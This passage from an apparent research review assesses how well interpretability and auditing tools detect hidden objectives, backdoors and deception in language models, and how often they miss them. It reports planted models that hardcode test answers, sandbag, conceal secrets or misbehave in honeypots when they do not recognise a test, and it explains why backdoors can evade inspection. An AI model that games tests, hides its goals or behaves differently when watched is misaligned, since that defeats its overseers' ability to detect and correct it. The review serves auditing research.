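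SAEs had one clear success, on models that are sceptical of AI regulation only when a user brings up specific legislation. In one version of this case, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 8 of 16 with an SAE. Latents for AI governance and for criticism of government led it to ask about policy. It did better with two of the black-box tools, finding the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs with each.

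In another case, the model cheats on impossible coding problems by hardcoding the expected test answers. One of its active SAE latents was for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent saw this clue, asked general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating. The connection is obvious to someone who already knows the behaviour, but an inspector of a production model wouldn't know it in advance.

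Sheshadri and colleagues didn't test SAEs under the best conditions. They used SAEs that other researchers had trained on the ordinary Llama, so no latent could have been learned from what the planting added. The tool also reported latents on only 50 fixed, generic prompts. One planted behaviour is to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and no white-box tool helped to find it, probably because generic prompts don't trigger it. A more capable agent might also make better use of the latents. The results therefore show how well the whole procedure worked and don't establish the limits of SAEs, though a certificate would also depend on a whole procedure.

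Black-box tools don't always do this well. The group cites a 2025 audit by Taylor and colleagues in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

Even with the best tool, the agent missed the behaviour in 42% of runs, even though, unlike a real inspector, it knew there was something to find and could make ten guesses. Every model in the benchmark has a planted behaviour, so the study doesn't measure how often the procedure would flag a harmless model. A tool that leads the agent to flag many behaviours could score well here and still make it almost impossible for a harmless model to pass.

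### When the model's own account is no help

Black-box tools may do well on such tests only because the models' answers reveal what was planted. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Pando*. They trained 720 copies of the smallest Gemma 2 model to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule about ten facts. In one scenario the question is whether to violate a safety policy, and a rule might be to answer yes when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. They also trained a third of the models to explain their true rule and another third to explain a false rule that used different facts. The rest had no training in explanation.

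An agent sees a model's answers to ten inputs, plus one tool's output on the same inputs. It then works out a rule and uses it to predict the model's answers to 90 other inputs. Guessing would be right about half the time.

| Extra tool | Models that explain truthfully | Models that don't explain | Models that explain falsely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| SAE | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
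| Prefilled explanation | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 75.8% | 77.9% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |

Gradients measure how much the answer would change if part of the input changed slightly, and relevance patching refines the same idea. Asking for an explanation works best when the model is truthful and makes results slightly worse when it isn't. The SAE makes no real difference in any column.

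Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any tool can add. Let *D* be the example answers, *V* the model's explanation and *W* the tool's output. Let *X* be a new input and *Y* the model's answer to it. Then the best possible accuracy with the tool exceeds the best possible accuracy without it by at most

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}$$

Here *I* is the information that *W* gives about *Y* beyond what the examples, the explanation and the new input give. If *I* is 0.02 nats (a unit of information), the tool can improve accuracy by at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points. If *I* is zero, the tool can't help, however readable its output is.

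The group checked whether each tool's scores could separate the facts a rule uses from those it ignores. Gradients and relevance patching both had an AUC above 0.79, while the SAE scores had an AUC of about 0.50, which is chance. Several of the other tools responded mainly to which facts were in the prompt, whatever the model did with them. A latent for deception can likewise respond merely because deception is the topic.

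The models are small, the rules are artificial, and the SAEs come from Gemma Scope and were trained before the rules were planted. New SAEs trained on the altered models might do better. But the setting is unusually easy, because the agent knows which ten facts could matter. Zhong and colleagues find it concerning that most white-box tools fail even under these conditions.

### Finding deception where researchers know it is

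Some studies report far better results on an easier question. In *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, Lim, Leow and Chia (2026) put a random string in the prompt of a small model, Qwen3-4B, told the model to keep it hidden, and then asked for it. They called a reply deceptive if it didn't reveal the string. They used transcoders like the one in *Circuit Tracing*, except that each layer had its own. Starting from words like "hidden" in the prompt, they traced connections between latents and identified 112 latents related to secrecy or concealment.

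Weakening the ten most common of these made the model reveal the string in every case where it had withheld it. Strengthening them made it withhold the string in 21% of the cases where it had revealed it. But strengthening them also made it reveal the string in half of the cases where it had withheld it, which is the opposite of what their labels imply. This suggests that interventions this strong partly just disrupt the reply.

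The study is reasonable evidence that some latents play a part in keeping a secret on request. It can't give a miss rate, because nothing was hidden from the researchers, who knew which prompts involved secrecy and which words to start from. They also didn't compare the transcoders with any simpler tool.

### Descriptions in place of latents

A newer method does without a dictionary. The natural language autoencoder (NLA) that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed at Anthropic turns an activation into a few short paragraphs of English, and then turns the paragraphs back into an activation. Two adapted copies of the model under study do the work. The verbalizer *V* takes an activation *h* and writes the text, and the reconstructor *R* sees only the text. Training makes this loss small:

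$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert_2^2$$

This is the first term of the SAE loss, with text in place of latents. It doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. To keep the text readable, the group first trains both copies on summaries that Claude wrote of the text leading up to each activation, then penalises the verbalizer for straying far from that style. The finished NLAs explain 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. A sentence can combine any concepts that English has words for, so an NLA doesn't need a separate unit for each concept. In principle, this avoids the worst problem with the first premise.

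In the rerun of the hidden-objective audit, agents with an NLA could find the root cause without access to the training data, while SAEs didn't help. A typical successful agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, applied the NLA to the reply, and found text describing this as a known bias of reward models. Some descriptions named the Oxford study, although the NLA's training text never mentioned it. The verbalizer's weights presumably contained this knowledge, because the verbalizer began as a copy of the model with the planted objective.

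This is the best result so far for a tool that reads activations without access to the training data, but it covers only one model and depended on a fortunate choice of layer. The group used a layer just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work had located a latent for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model often mentioned individual biases but never the reward model. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose.

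Tests on Taboo models give a better idea of how often an NLA misses something. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied NLAs to twelve such models, made by training four open models to hide one of three words. The descriptions stated the secret word at 14% to 27% of token positions. Most descriptions therefore leave the word out, but an auditor who reads them at many positions will probably see it.

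*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) found that descriptions of Taboo models named the secret word far more often at the start of the model's reply than anywhere else. For six of the secret words, the natural language autoencoder (NLA) did better with activations from an early layer than with those from the layer it was trained on. A version that reads 28 layers at once improved on these six cases.

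They also found that more training can make an NLA worse for auditing. All their test scores rose early on, but some later fell while the reconstruction kept improving. One of these tests measures whether descriptions reveal the period when a book was written. If a detail does little to help rebuild the activation, the verbalizer may replace it with one that helps more. SAEs neglect rare features for much the same reason.

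### Identifying an activation without explaining it

A description can be good enough to rebuild an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, give the example of an activation that occurs around words like "sorry". Suppose the natural language autoencoder (NLA) mentions these words and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the mention of the words. Replacing the claim about bad news with a false one, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would then hardly change the score. If the added claim does affect the reconstruction, it raises the score when it moves the vector closer to the original, whether or not it is true.

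Earlier evidence supports this. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system by Chalnev. Its descriptions were specific enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes classified the same activations better than the system did.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues partly answer the objection. They found that deleting a true claim about the input text from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. But the difference was noisy, the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, and the test didn't cover claims about the model's reasoning. In another experiment, the system prompt implied that even numbers earn a reward, and the model gave even numbers although the user had asked for odd ones. When the group edited the description to say that even numbers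 earn a penalty and converted the edit into a change to the activation, the model gave odd numbers more often. For Šekrst and Geld, this shows that the activation affects the choice, but not that it is a belief about rewards.

The objection is weaker when something has been planted, because researchers know the answer and can check whether a description is right. They can't do this for a hidden objective in a production model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise treating NLA descriptions as a source of hypotheses to confirm by other means. This works when a description mentions something suspicious, but otherwise there is no hypothesis to confirm. Šekrst and Geld warn that a regulator might take a description with nothing suspicious in it as evidence that the model has nothing hidden, and nothing in the training of an NLA would justify that.

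### How many cases there are

To bound the miss rate at 1% with 95% confidence, inspectors must find every one of 299 independent planted cases, as calculated earlier. The table applies the same calculation to the main audits, on the generous assumption that the inspectors found everything. The last two columns count each kind of planted content once, because models made from the same recipe are not independent.

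| Audit | Planted models | Bound on the miss rate if all found | Kinds of content | Bound if all found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | 1 | 95% | 1 | 95% |
| Cywiński and colleagues | 6 | 39% | 3 | 63% |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | 56 | 5.2% | 14 | 19% |
| Zhong and colleagues | 720 | 0.4% | 1 | 95% |

The four teams in the hidden-objective audit all studied the same model, so they count as one case. Their results give some evidence of how much auditors vary, but not of how well an audit would work on other objectives. The 720 models in *Pando* each have their own rule, but every rule is a short series of checks on ten listed facts. Together, the four audits cover about 19 kinds of content, and even a perfect record on 19 independent cases would only support an upper bound of about 15% on the miss rate.

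The actual record is much worse, so the number of cases isn't yet the main limit. The best tool in *AuditBench* has a 42% miss rate. Assuming no false alarms, a clean result from it would lower the probability of hidden content from 5% to 2.2%. A clean result from chat alone would lower it only to 3.3%, and adding SAEs would change that very little.

These averages also depend on which behaviours the researchers chose to plant, because some were much easier to find than others. By chatting alone, the *AuditBench* agent found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, a miss rate of 6%. It found a habit of agreeing with mistaken users in only 17 of 64, a miss rate of 73%.

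### Whether planted content resembles the real thing

Planted content is probably easier to find than content that arises in ordinary training. Researchers usually plant it by briefly training a finished model on a narrow subject. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Minder and others, which found that such training leaves readable traces in a model's activations. In an earlier draft of their paper, Cywiński and colleagues trained the Taboo models without any unrelated conversations, and the activations became so biased towards the secret word that white-box tools looked unrealistically effective. They then added ten times as much unrelated chat as secret-related data, and the tools did worse.

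In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) found that, even before a model generated any tokens, NLAs could recover what it had been fine-tuned to do. The most informative positions came before the user's prompt. An objective that a model picked up gradually, from scattered examples in a large, varied training set, seems much less likely to show up everywhere like this. Cywiński and colleagues likewise expect secrets that arise naturally to be more spread out in a model's activations, and so harder to find.

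Naturally occurring problems could also be easier to find than planted ones, because they may involve no concealment. Researchers train planted models to conceal the planted content, and many of the models in *AuditBench* readily disclosed it before that step. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, for example, sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. NLA descriptions suggested that the model had wrongly inferred the user's native language, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues traced this to training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. The model did not hide the problem. But the researchers investigated only because the behaviour was obvious, so cases like this can't show how often an inspection misses a problem with no visible sign.

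*AuditBench* plants the same 14 behaviours using different training methods, which gives some idea of how much the method affects detection. Averaged over the tools, agents succeeded on 51.3% of runs when the models had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing, but on only 22.2% when the models had learned from conversations and had the harsher training. On average, white-box tools helped with the easiest group of models but did slightly worse than chatting alone on models with the harsher training.

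A model's internals might also adapt to inspection, which planted cases of this kind do not measure.

Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on models made in many different ways, since nobody knows which training method best imitates the problems of future models. This would expose tools that work only on easy cases. But to turn the results into a miss rate for a production model, a developer would have to decide how much weight to give each method, and those weights can't be determined from the benchmark. If the easiest and hardest groups of models each got half the weight, the miss rate would be about 63%. Putting all the weight on the easiest group would lower it by 15 percentage points, and putting it all on the hardest would raise it by the same amount.

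## Methods that bound what they miss

A miss rate measured on planted cases applies to a production model only if real hidden content resembles what the researchers planted. Some methods try to avoid this assumption by using the model itself to calculate a limit on what they could miss. For a clean result to carry a guarantee, a method needs a precise definition of the behaviour it rules out, a set of inputs it covers, and a limit on what the unexplained part of the model can do on those inputs.

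Ordinary testing already gives a weak guarantee. If a behaviour never appears in *n* random inputs, its rate on inputs of that kind is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. If it never appears in ten million tests, the bound still allows about 300 cases in a billion conversations. The bound doesn't apply to users who search for the trigger on purpose. An SAE doesn't give a stronger guarantee, because nobody has bounded the effect of its reconstruction error on untested inputs, and a label such as "deception" is not a precise definition.

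### Compact proofs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) judge an explanation of a model by whether it shortens a proof of the model's accuracy. They trained 151 transformers, each with a single attention layer, to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are only about 17 million possible inputs, so they could prove a model's exact accuracy by running it on all of them.

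To find shorter proofs, the group worked out how the models solve the task. A model pays about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the number one below it, and copies the number it attends to. Because of how attention averages its inputs, a model that is right on certain inputs with at most three different numbers must also be right on the more varied inputs built from them. Checking only the simpler inputs takes about four million times less computation. The group shortened the proofs further by approximating parts of the calculation based on this explanation, and assuming that whatever the approximations omit takes the values that would hurt accuracy most.

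| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use approximations | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder worst cases | 2 million | 34.9% |

The last two rows differ in how they combine worst cases. Suppose one term is 0 when *y* is 0 and 10 when *y* is 1, while another is 10 when *y* is 0 and 0 when *y* is 1. Their sum is always 10, but adding their separate minimums gives a lower bound of 0, because the minimums occur at different values of *y*. Someone who understands that both terms depend on *y* can prove a lower bound of 10.

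SAEs lack this worst-case treatment of the unexplained part. But a proof of 95.3% accuracy still leaves nearly 800,000 inputs on which the model could be wrong, and one of them could be the exact input that triggers a backdoor. Researchers could run this toy model on all of those inputs, but even 5% of the possible ten-token prompts would be far too many to run on a language model.

The bigger obstacle is that worst-case errors compound. When Gross and colleagues approximated each of several matrices separately, the resulting bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, and the proof became useless. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives a formula for how such a bound grows through a network. If layer *l* can magnify an incoming error by at most a factor *K*, and the explanation of that layer adds a new error of at most *δ*, the total error after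 the layer satisfies

$$\varepsilon_l \le K\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \delta$$

With *δ* = 0.01, the bound after 40 layers is 0.4 if *K* = 1 and about 11 billion if *K* = 2. The true errors may mostly cancel, but a proof can't rely on this without showing why.

The same paper also describes an attempt to avoid writing each proof by hand. It starts from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that uses one set of latents to reconstruct several layers. The proof approximates the input to each neuron by the contribution of its most important latent, then bounds the error from ignoring the others. In an ordinary crosscoder for a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the top latent supplied about 30% of the total. An extra training penalty raised this to 80%, but also increased reconstruction loss by about 20%.

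The method gives useful bounds for individual feed-forward layers, but not yet for a whole model. Even a successful proof of this kind would cover only the model's loss on a particular dataset, so it wouldn't rule out a trigger missing from the dataset.

Other formal methods have reached larger models by proving narrower claims. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) works at the scale of GPT-2 but verifies only a circuit with three connections that closes quotation marks, on 1,280 specified prompts. To do this, it removes the model's normalisation steps and replaces some attention heads with short programs. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies how attention behaves on all inputs within some distance of a given one, and demonstrates this across up to four layers of a synthetic transformer. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that proof and verification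 methods still work only on small models.

### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, has a less demanding aim. Instead of a proof, it wants a good estimate of how often a model would do something specific. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, state the problem as estimating

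$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\left[\,C(M(x)) = 1\,\right]$$

Here *D* is a precisely specified source of inputs, *M* is the model and *C* is a test that returns 1 when the output shows the behaviour in question. If the probability of that behaviour is far below 1/*n*, *n* random samples will almost always contain no examples of it, whether the probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

Importance sampling makes a rare output more common in the test sample, then corrects the estimate for the change. Suppose a trigger word has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in a random input and always causes the output. A researcher can put the word in half of the inputs and count each resulting output as 1/500,000, which gives the right average of one in a million. But the researcher must find the trigger first, and if the search fails, the estimate can be zero even though the backdoor exists.

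The other approach, activation extrapolation, doesn't need an example of the event. The main version splits the model's final activation into two uncorrelated parts, treats them as independent and combines each sample's first part with every sample's second part. About 65,000 samples then give more than four billion combinations, some of which may produce the rare output. But the independence assumption could fail if a backdoor makes both parts change together only on a trigger that the samples don't include.

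Wu and Hilton tested these methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. The target outputs were single tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and they estimated the true values from more than four billion random inputs per model and input source. Importance sampling and extrapolation both beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. They are still interested in extrapolation because importance sampling is at least as hard as searching for a bad input, and developers already do that search in adversarial training.

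*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones. An event with a probability of one in 100 million might become eight steps, each with a probability of one in ten. This should work well if some score rises gradually as inputs get closer to causing the event. A trigger that works like a password, with no effect until every character is right, may have no such steps.

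None of these estimates is a bound, so an estimate of 10⁻⁸ doesn't rule out a true probability of 10⁻⁴. The formula also needs a test *C* that a computer can apply. Such a test is easy to write for a single token, but nobody has written one for "sabotages the user's work".

### ARC's later work

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center reorganised its research around outperforming random sampling, as its *Competing with sampling* explains. Hilton's talk on this work, *Low probability estimation*, describes the underlying conjecture that whatever researchers can estimate by sampling, they should be able to estimate at least as well by analysing the model's structure.

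The best evidence for the conjecture comes from Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. An MLP is a plain feed-forward network without attention. Their method takes statistics that describe the inputs as a whole, such as means and covariances, and calculates how each layer changes them, without running any individual input through the network.

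For example, suppose a neuron computes 3*x*₁ + 4*x*₂, where the inputs are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The result has mean 0 and variance 9 + 16 = 25, so its standard deviation is 5. The probability that it exceeds 25, which is five standard deviations above the mean, is about 3 in ten million. Observing this even once would take several million random inputs.

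Later layers are harder because their inputs are no longer normally distributed, so the method also tracks higher-order statistics. In networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it needed roughly 10 to 100 times less computation than sampling to reach the same accuracy. With about as much computation as sampling needs for 5,695 inputs, it also estimated the probabilities of rare events, around two in a million, with a relative error under 30%. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling.

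Wu and colleagues prove that their method beats sampling on average error over networks with random weights, provided the networks have a fixed depth and are sufficiently wide. But training makes weights far from random, and someone planting a backdoor chooses them deliberately. The group expects that handling trained or backdoored networks will require information about how the weights came about, such as the course of training.

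The gap between random and trained networks is large. *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained models from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), includes one with 432 parameters. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to match random sampling on most of the larger models in the collection, including this one.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) eventually plans to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and train the model until that estimate is acceptably small, according to its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. *Returning to ARC*, a post by the centre's executive director, calls the research agenda "an ambitious bet". If it succeeded, the estimates could cover triggers that nobody had found, which is the hardest part of the problem and one that few proposals address directly.

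### Splitting up the weights

An SAE splits up activations, which depend on the input, while parameter decomposition splits up the weights, which are the same for every input. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that if training writes a model's mechanisms into its weights, researchers should look for them there. The weights also contain whatever the model would do on an unknown trigger, even if no test has activated it.

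*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first version, partly because sparse dictionaries leave reconstruction errors and lack canonical units. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) say that version needed too much computation and was too sensitive to its settings, and they offer a more practical one in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied a third version to a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*.

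They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts plus a leftover:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top} + \Delta$$

Each part reads from one direction, *v*, and writes to one direction, *u*. As a small example,

$$\begin{pmatrix}3 & 0.1\\ 0 & 2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}3 & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0 & 0\\ 0 & 2\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0 & 0.1\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

where the last matrix is the leftover. On the input (1, 0), only the first part does anything, so removing the second wouldn't change the output. On (0, 1), the second part gives (0, 2) and the leftover adds 0.1 to the first coordinate.

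The sum is always exact, but only because the leftover is defined as whatever the parts don't cover. It is harder to show that the model needs only a few parts on any given input. A second network predicts which parts are needed for each token. Training then removes the other parts by random amounts, and also by amounts that an adversary chooses to do the most damage. The output should barely change, however much of each of these is removed. This is stricter than always removing them all together, which could make two parts that cancel each other out look unnecessary.

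The decomposition has about 10,000 parts in regular use, and the model needs an average of 205 of them per token. With all the parts but no leftover, the model predicts text as well as it did after 82% of its pretraining. With only the parts judged necessary, that figure falls to between 8% and 12%. For GPT-4, it fell to about 10% when an SAE replaced the activations at one layer. The result is therefore respectable for a decomposition that covers nearly all of a model, but the comparison is rough because the two models are so different.

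The adversarial test comes closest to a guarantee, but the decomposition fails it when the adversary searches for enough steps. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the original output and the altered one, which is zero when the predictions are identical. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320. Guessing uniformly among the model's 50,277 tokens would give at most 10.8. They argue that complete robustness may not be desirable, since even a correct decomposition might not withstand every combination of removals. But without it, an inspector can't set aside the supposedly unnecessary parts. A lower divergence wouldn't give a bound either, because a stronger adversary might still find a more damaging combination.

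Rare triggers remain a problem too. Bushnaq and colleagues count a part as alive if its average importance is above one in a million. A mechanism that the model needs on one token in a billion would fall far below this threshold, even if the decomposition had given it a separate part. An inspector could in principle examine every unused part and the leftover, which isn't possible with features that an SAE never learned. But a part that no known text activates is as hard to label as a latent that never fires. The largest Gemma 3 model is also about 400 times the size of the model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed.

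### Models built to be readable

Developers could instead train a model that is easier to inspect. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), from OpenAI, describes models trained so that most of their weights are zero. The circuits that perform a set of simple tasks were about 16 times smaller in these models than in ordinary models with a similar pretraining loss. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance, which suggests that the tasks depend on these circuits.

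If the weight between two units is zero, the first can't directly affect the second on any input, including untested ones. An inactive latent doesn't give this assurance, because it may activate on another prompt. Even with a zero weight, though, the first unit can still affect the second through other units, and the inspector has to understand all the nonzero weights.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained one at a time, far more than in an ordinary model of 70 million parameters. As with SAEs, the explanations cover many parts of the model but not all. The paper also notes that one weight can contribute differently to many circuits, so an explanation based on one kind of text may not hold for another.

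OpenAI's researchers also trained sparse models alongside an existing ordinary one, using linear maps called bridges to convert between the two models' activations. This could help people understand a model that a developer already uses. But a guarantee about the sparse model wouldn't carry over to the original, because the bridges match the two models' activations only approximately and the original still has all its weights.

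Using a model's own neurons avoids reconstruction error, since they are part of the model. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B account almost completely for its choice between singular and plural verbs in a standard test. Circuits built from neurons were about as small as those built from SAE latents, which weakens the case for accepting an SAE's errors in return for simpler circuits. But the result covers only one behaviour on one set of sentences, and it does not bound what the same neurons do elsewhere.

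### Comparing a model with a reference

A developer may be satisfied with a weaker claim, that a new model has no hidden content beyond what an older model already had. The inspector then has to examine only the differences. Crosscoders can compare models as well as layers. One set of latents reconstructs the activations of both models on the same text, and each latent has a separate output direction for each model:

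$$\hat{x}_A = D_A\,z, \qquad \hat{x}_B = D_B\,z$$

If a latent's direction has length 1 in model B and nearly 0 in model A, the latent seems specific to B. The inspector has to choose a cutoff for "nearly 0", and some versions of the sparsity penalty make shared latents look specific to one model.

Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, train one dictionary of 65,536 latents on four reference models and interpret it once. For a new model, they fit only a linear map from these latents to its activations. They then train a second, smaller SAE on whatever the map fails to reconstruct, so any differences from the reference models end up there.

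They tested this with five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from different developers, holding out either Mistral or Qwen as the new model. In each held-out model, they planted three objectives: promoting an invented dessert brand, defending Ptolemy's astronomy and advocating the Flying Spaghetti Monster. In all six runs, the top-ranked latent in the second SAE matched the planted objective. In Mistral, the best-matching latent ranked 12th with an ordinary SAE and 9th with a crosscoder. Suppressing the six highest-ranked directions reduced the planted behaviour from 100% of replies to zero.

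These rankings came from comparing transcripts that showed the planted objective with transcripts that didn't. An inspector who already has such transcripts knows roughly what to look for, so the perfect score doesn't measure how often a blind search would miss the objective.

The differences were also large. The shared latents left 59% of the variance unexplained in Mistral and 73% in Qwen. That left most of the variance to the second SAE, which has its own reconstruction error. On ordinary text, this SAE had about 2,900 live latents for Mistral and 6,700 for Qwen. That is much less to read than a full dictionary, but the comparison covers only the texts that researchers run through the models, so it will miss any difference caused by a trigger that isn't in those texts.

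A relative claim is also limited by whatever inspectors missed in the reference. Wu and Che acknowledge that anything all the reference models share will look normal. Using the second SAE, they found a group of latents in Qwen about emergency powers, media suspensions and law and order. Weakening the corresponding direction reduced Qwen's refusals on a set of political prompts from 100% to 64%. They warn that if the references had included models with more similar training, the group might have been absorbed into the shared dictionary. The comparison would then have missed it, even though Qwen itself was unchanged.

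The probability that the new model has undetected hidden content is at most the sum of two others:

$$P(\text{new}) \le P(\text{missed in the reference}) + P(\text{added later and missed})$$

Suppose there is a 5% chance that inspectors missed something in the reference, and a 1% chance that each new release adds something the comparison misses. The chance that the first release contains something undetected is then at most 6%. If each release is compared with the one before it, the bound rises to 15% by the tenth. Better comparisons can reduce the 1% added per release, but the initial 5% remains until someone inspects the original reference more thoroughly.

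### What theory rules out

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a model can contain planted behaviours that no efficient test can find. This limits every method in this section, since a method that always found such behaviours would need an impractical amount of computation or break the cryptography.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), by Christiano and colleagues, examines which classes of function can be defended against backdoors. Its definition requires the attacker's method to work for a randomly chosen trigger. The paper proves that, without limits on computation, defending a class is exactly as hard as learning it, where learning means predicting a function's outputs from examples.

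Two simple classes show why defence and learning go together. The first contains functions that return yes for every number above some cutoff and no for every number below it. A few examples are enough to locate the cutoff roughly. An attacker who must stay within the class can change the output at the trigger only by moving the cutoff past it, which changes every output in between. If the trigger is random, it is usually far from the cutoff, so the change is easy to detect. An attacker who could pick the trigger would choose a number next to the cutoff and change almost no other outputs.

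The second class contains every possible table of yes-or-no answers. Knowing some entries doesn't help predict the others, so the class is hard to learn. Changing one random entry gives another table in the class, so a defender who sees only the changed table can't detect the change.

With realistic limits on computation, defence becomes strictly easier than learning, so a defender can protect some classes that no efficient method can learn. But defence is impossible for classes rich enough to support obfuscation, which means rewriting a program to hide how it works without changing what it does. Large neural networks can imitate arbitrary logic circuits, so the class of all such networks is presumably rich enough, in which case no efficient defence would work on every network.

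This worst-case result doesn't settle what ordinary training produces. Nobody knows an efficient way to factor every large number on an ordinary computer, but most numbers have a small factor that is easy to find. The hard cases are mainly numbers that someone built by multiplying two large primes. Similarly, the impossibility result concerns networks that an attacker has obfuscated, and there is no evident reason to expect gradient descent on ordinary data to produce such networks.

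The result therefore matters most to a developer who receives a model's weights from someone they don't trust. Hidden content may be much easier to find in a model the developer trained themselves, but no theorem guarantees this. Unlike the defender in the theorem, that developer has a record of the model's training.

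## What developers conclude from a clean inspection

A developer can combine a model's training record with tests of its behaviour and an inspection of its internals. The inspection might support the claim that some content is present, that hidden content is less likely than before, or that hidden content is absent. It matters which of these claims developers make about the models they release.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5

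Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), published with the model, describes what the company believes was the first pre-release inspection of a leading model's internals. The researchers trained an SAE on the middle layer of a version saved during post-training, the later stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. They then ran an early version and the final one on several sets of prompts and ranked the latents by how much their average activation changed between the two.

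Some of the prompts were honeypots, scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave, for example by deleting files that incriminate it. On these, the latents that had strengthened most included ones for fake or suspicious content, fiction and machine-generated text. For one set of honeypots, the researchers measured the latents on the prompts alone, so the model's own remarks about being tested can't explain the increase. They think the model could probably already recognise tests early in post-training, but that this recognition became more prominent.

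To see whether recognising tests affected the model's behaviour, the developers suppressed 14 directions, ten of them from latents, and reran 100 honeypots with each. Without suppression, the model said it was in a test more than 80% of the time and never misbehaved. Suppressing any of the directions made such remarks rarer, and suppressing some of them raised the rate of misbehaviour, to 8–9% at most. Equally strong changes along ten random latents caused no misbehaviour. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved about 11% of the time with nothing suppressed.

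If a model never misbehaves on 100 prompts, its misbehaviour rate on similar prompts would normally be below about 3%, with 95% confidence. Given these results, that bound may hold only while the model treats the scenario as a test. The effect of suppressing the test-awareness directions varied a good deal. It raised misbehaviour to a few percent at most on a test of research sabotage, and not at all on one about financial crimes. Anthropic also can't rule out that some of these directions represent ethical restraint too.

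The card also reports that the comparison turned up no latents for deception or secrecy. The company takes this as tentative evidence against strategic deception and calls its experiments "far from airtight".

The ranking is a weak test for hidden content because it uses averages. If a secrecy latent rises from 0 to 10 on one token in 10,000, its average rises by only 0.001. A punctuation latent that rises by 0.01 on every token would rank higher, because its average increase is ten times as large. Several of the top-ranked latents in the card concern formatting, such as colons in structured data. A secrecy latent that was equally active in both versions wouldn't appear in the ranking.

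The researchers also compared versions without latents, by exaggerating the difference between their outputs. If *z* is the score that a model gives to a possible next token, they sampled from

$$z_{\text{amplified}} = z_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{new}} - z_{\text{old}})$$

With α = 1, a token that scores 2 in the new model and 1 in the old one gets an amplified score of 3. This amplification made Claude Sonnet 4.5 identify tests more often and earlier in its replies. The method can make a rare new tendency easier to see, but it misses the same things as other comparisons with a reference model.

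### Claude Mythos Preview

In 2026, Anthropic used latents to search Claude Mythos Preview's training transcripts. Its researchers listed concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended), then used pairs of contrasting texts to find latents for them. They flagged a transcript if the strongest activation of one of these latents was in the top 1% of a reference set. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups, and the pipeline discarded those in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction. People then read the most worrying groups.

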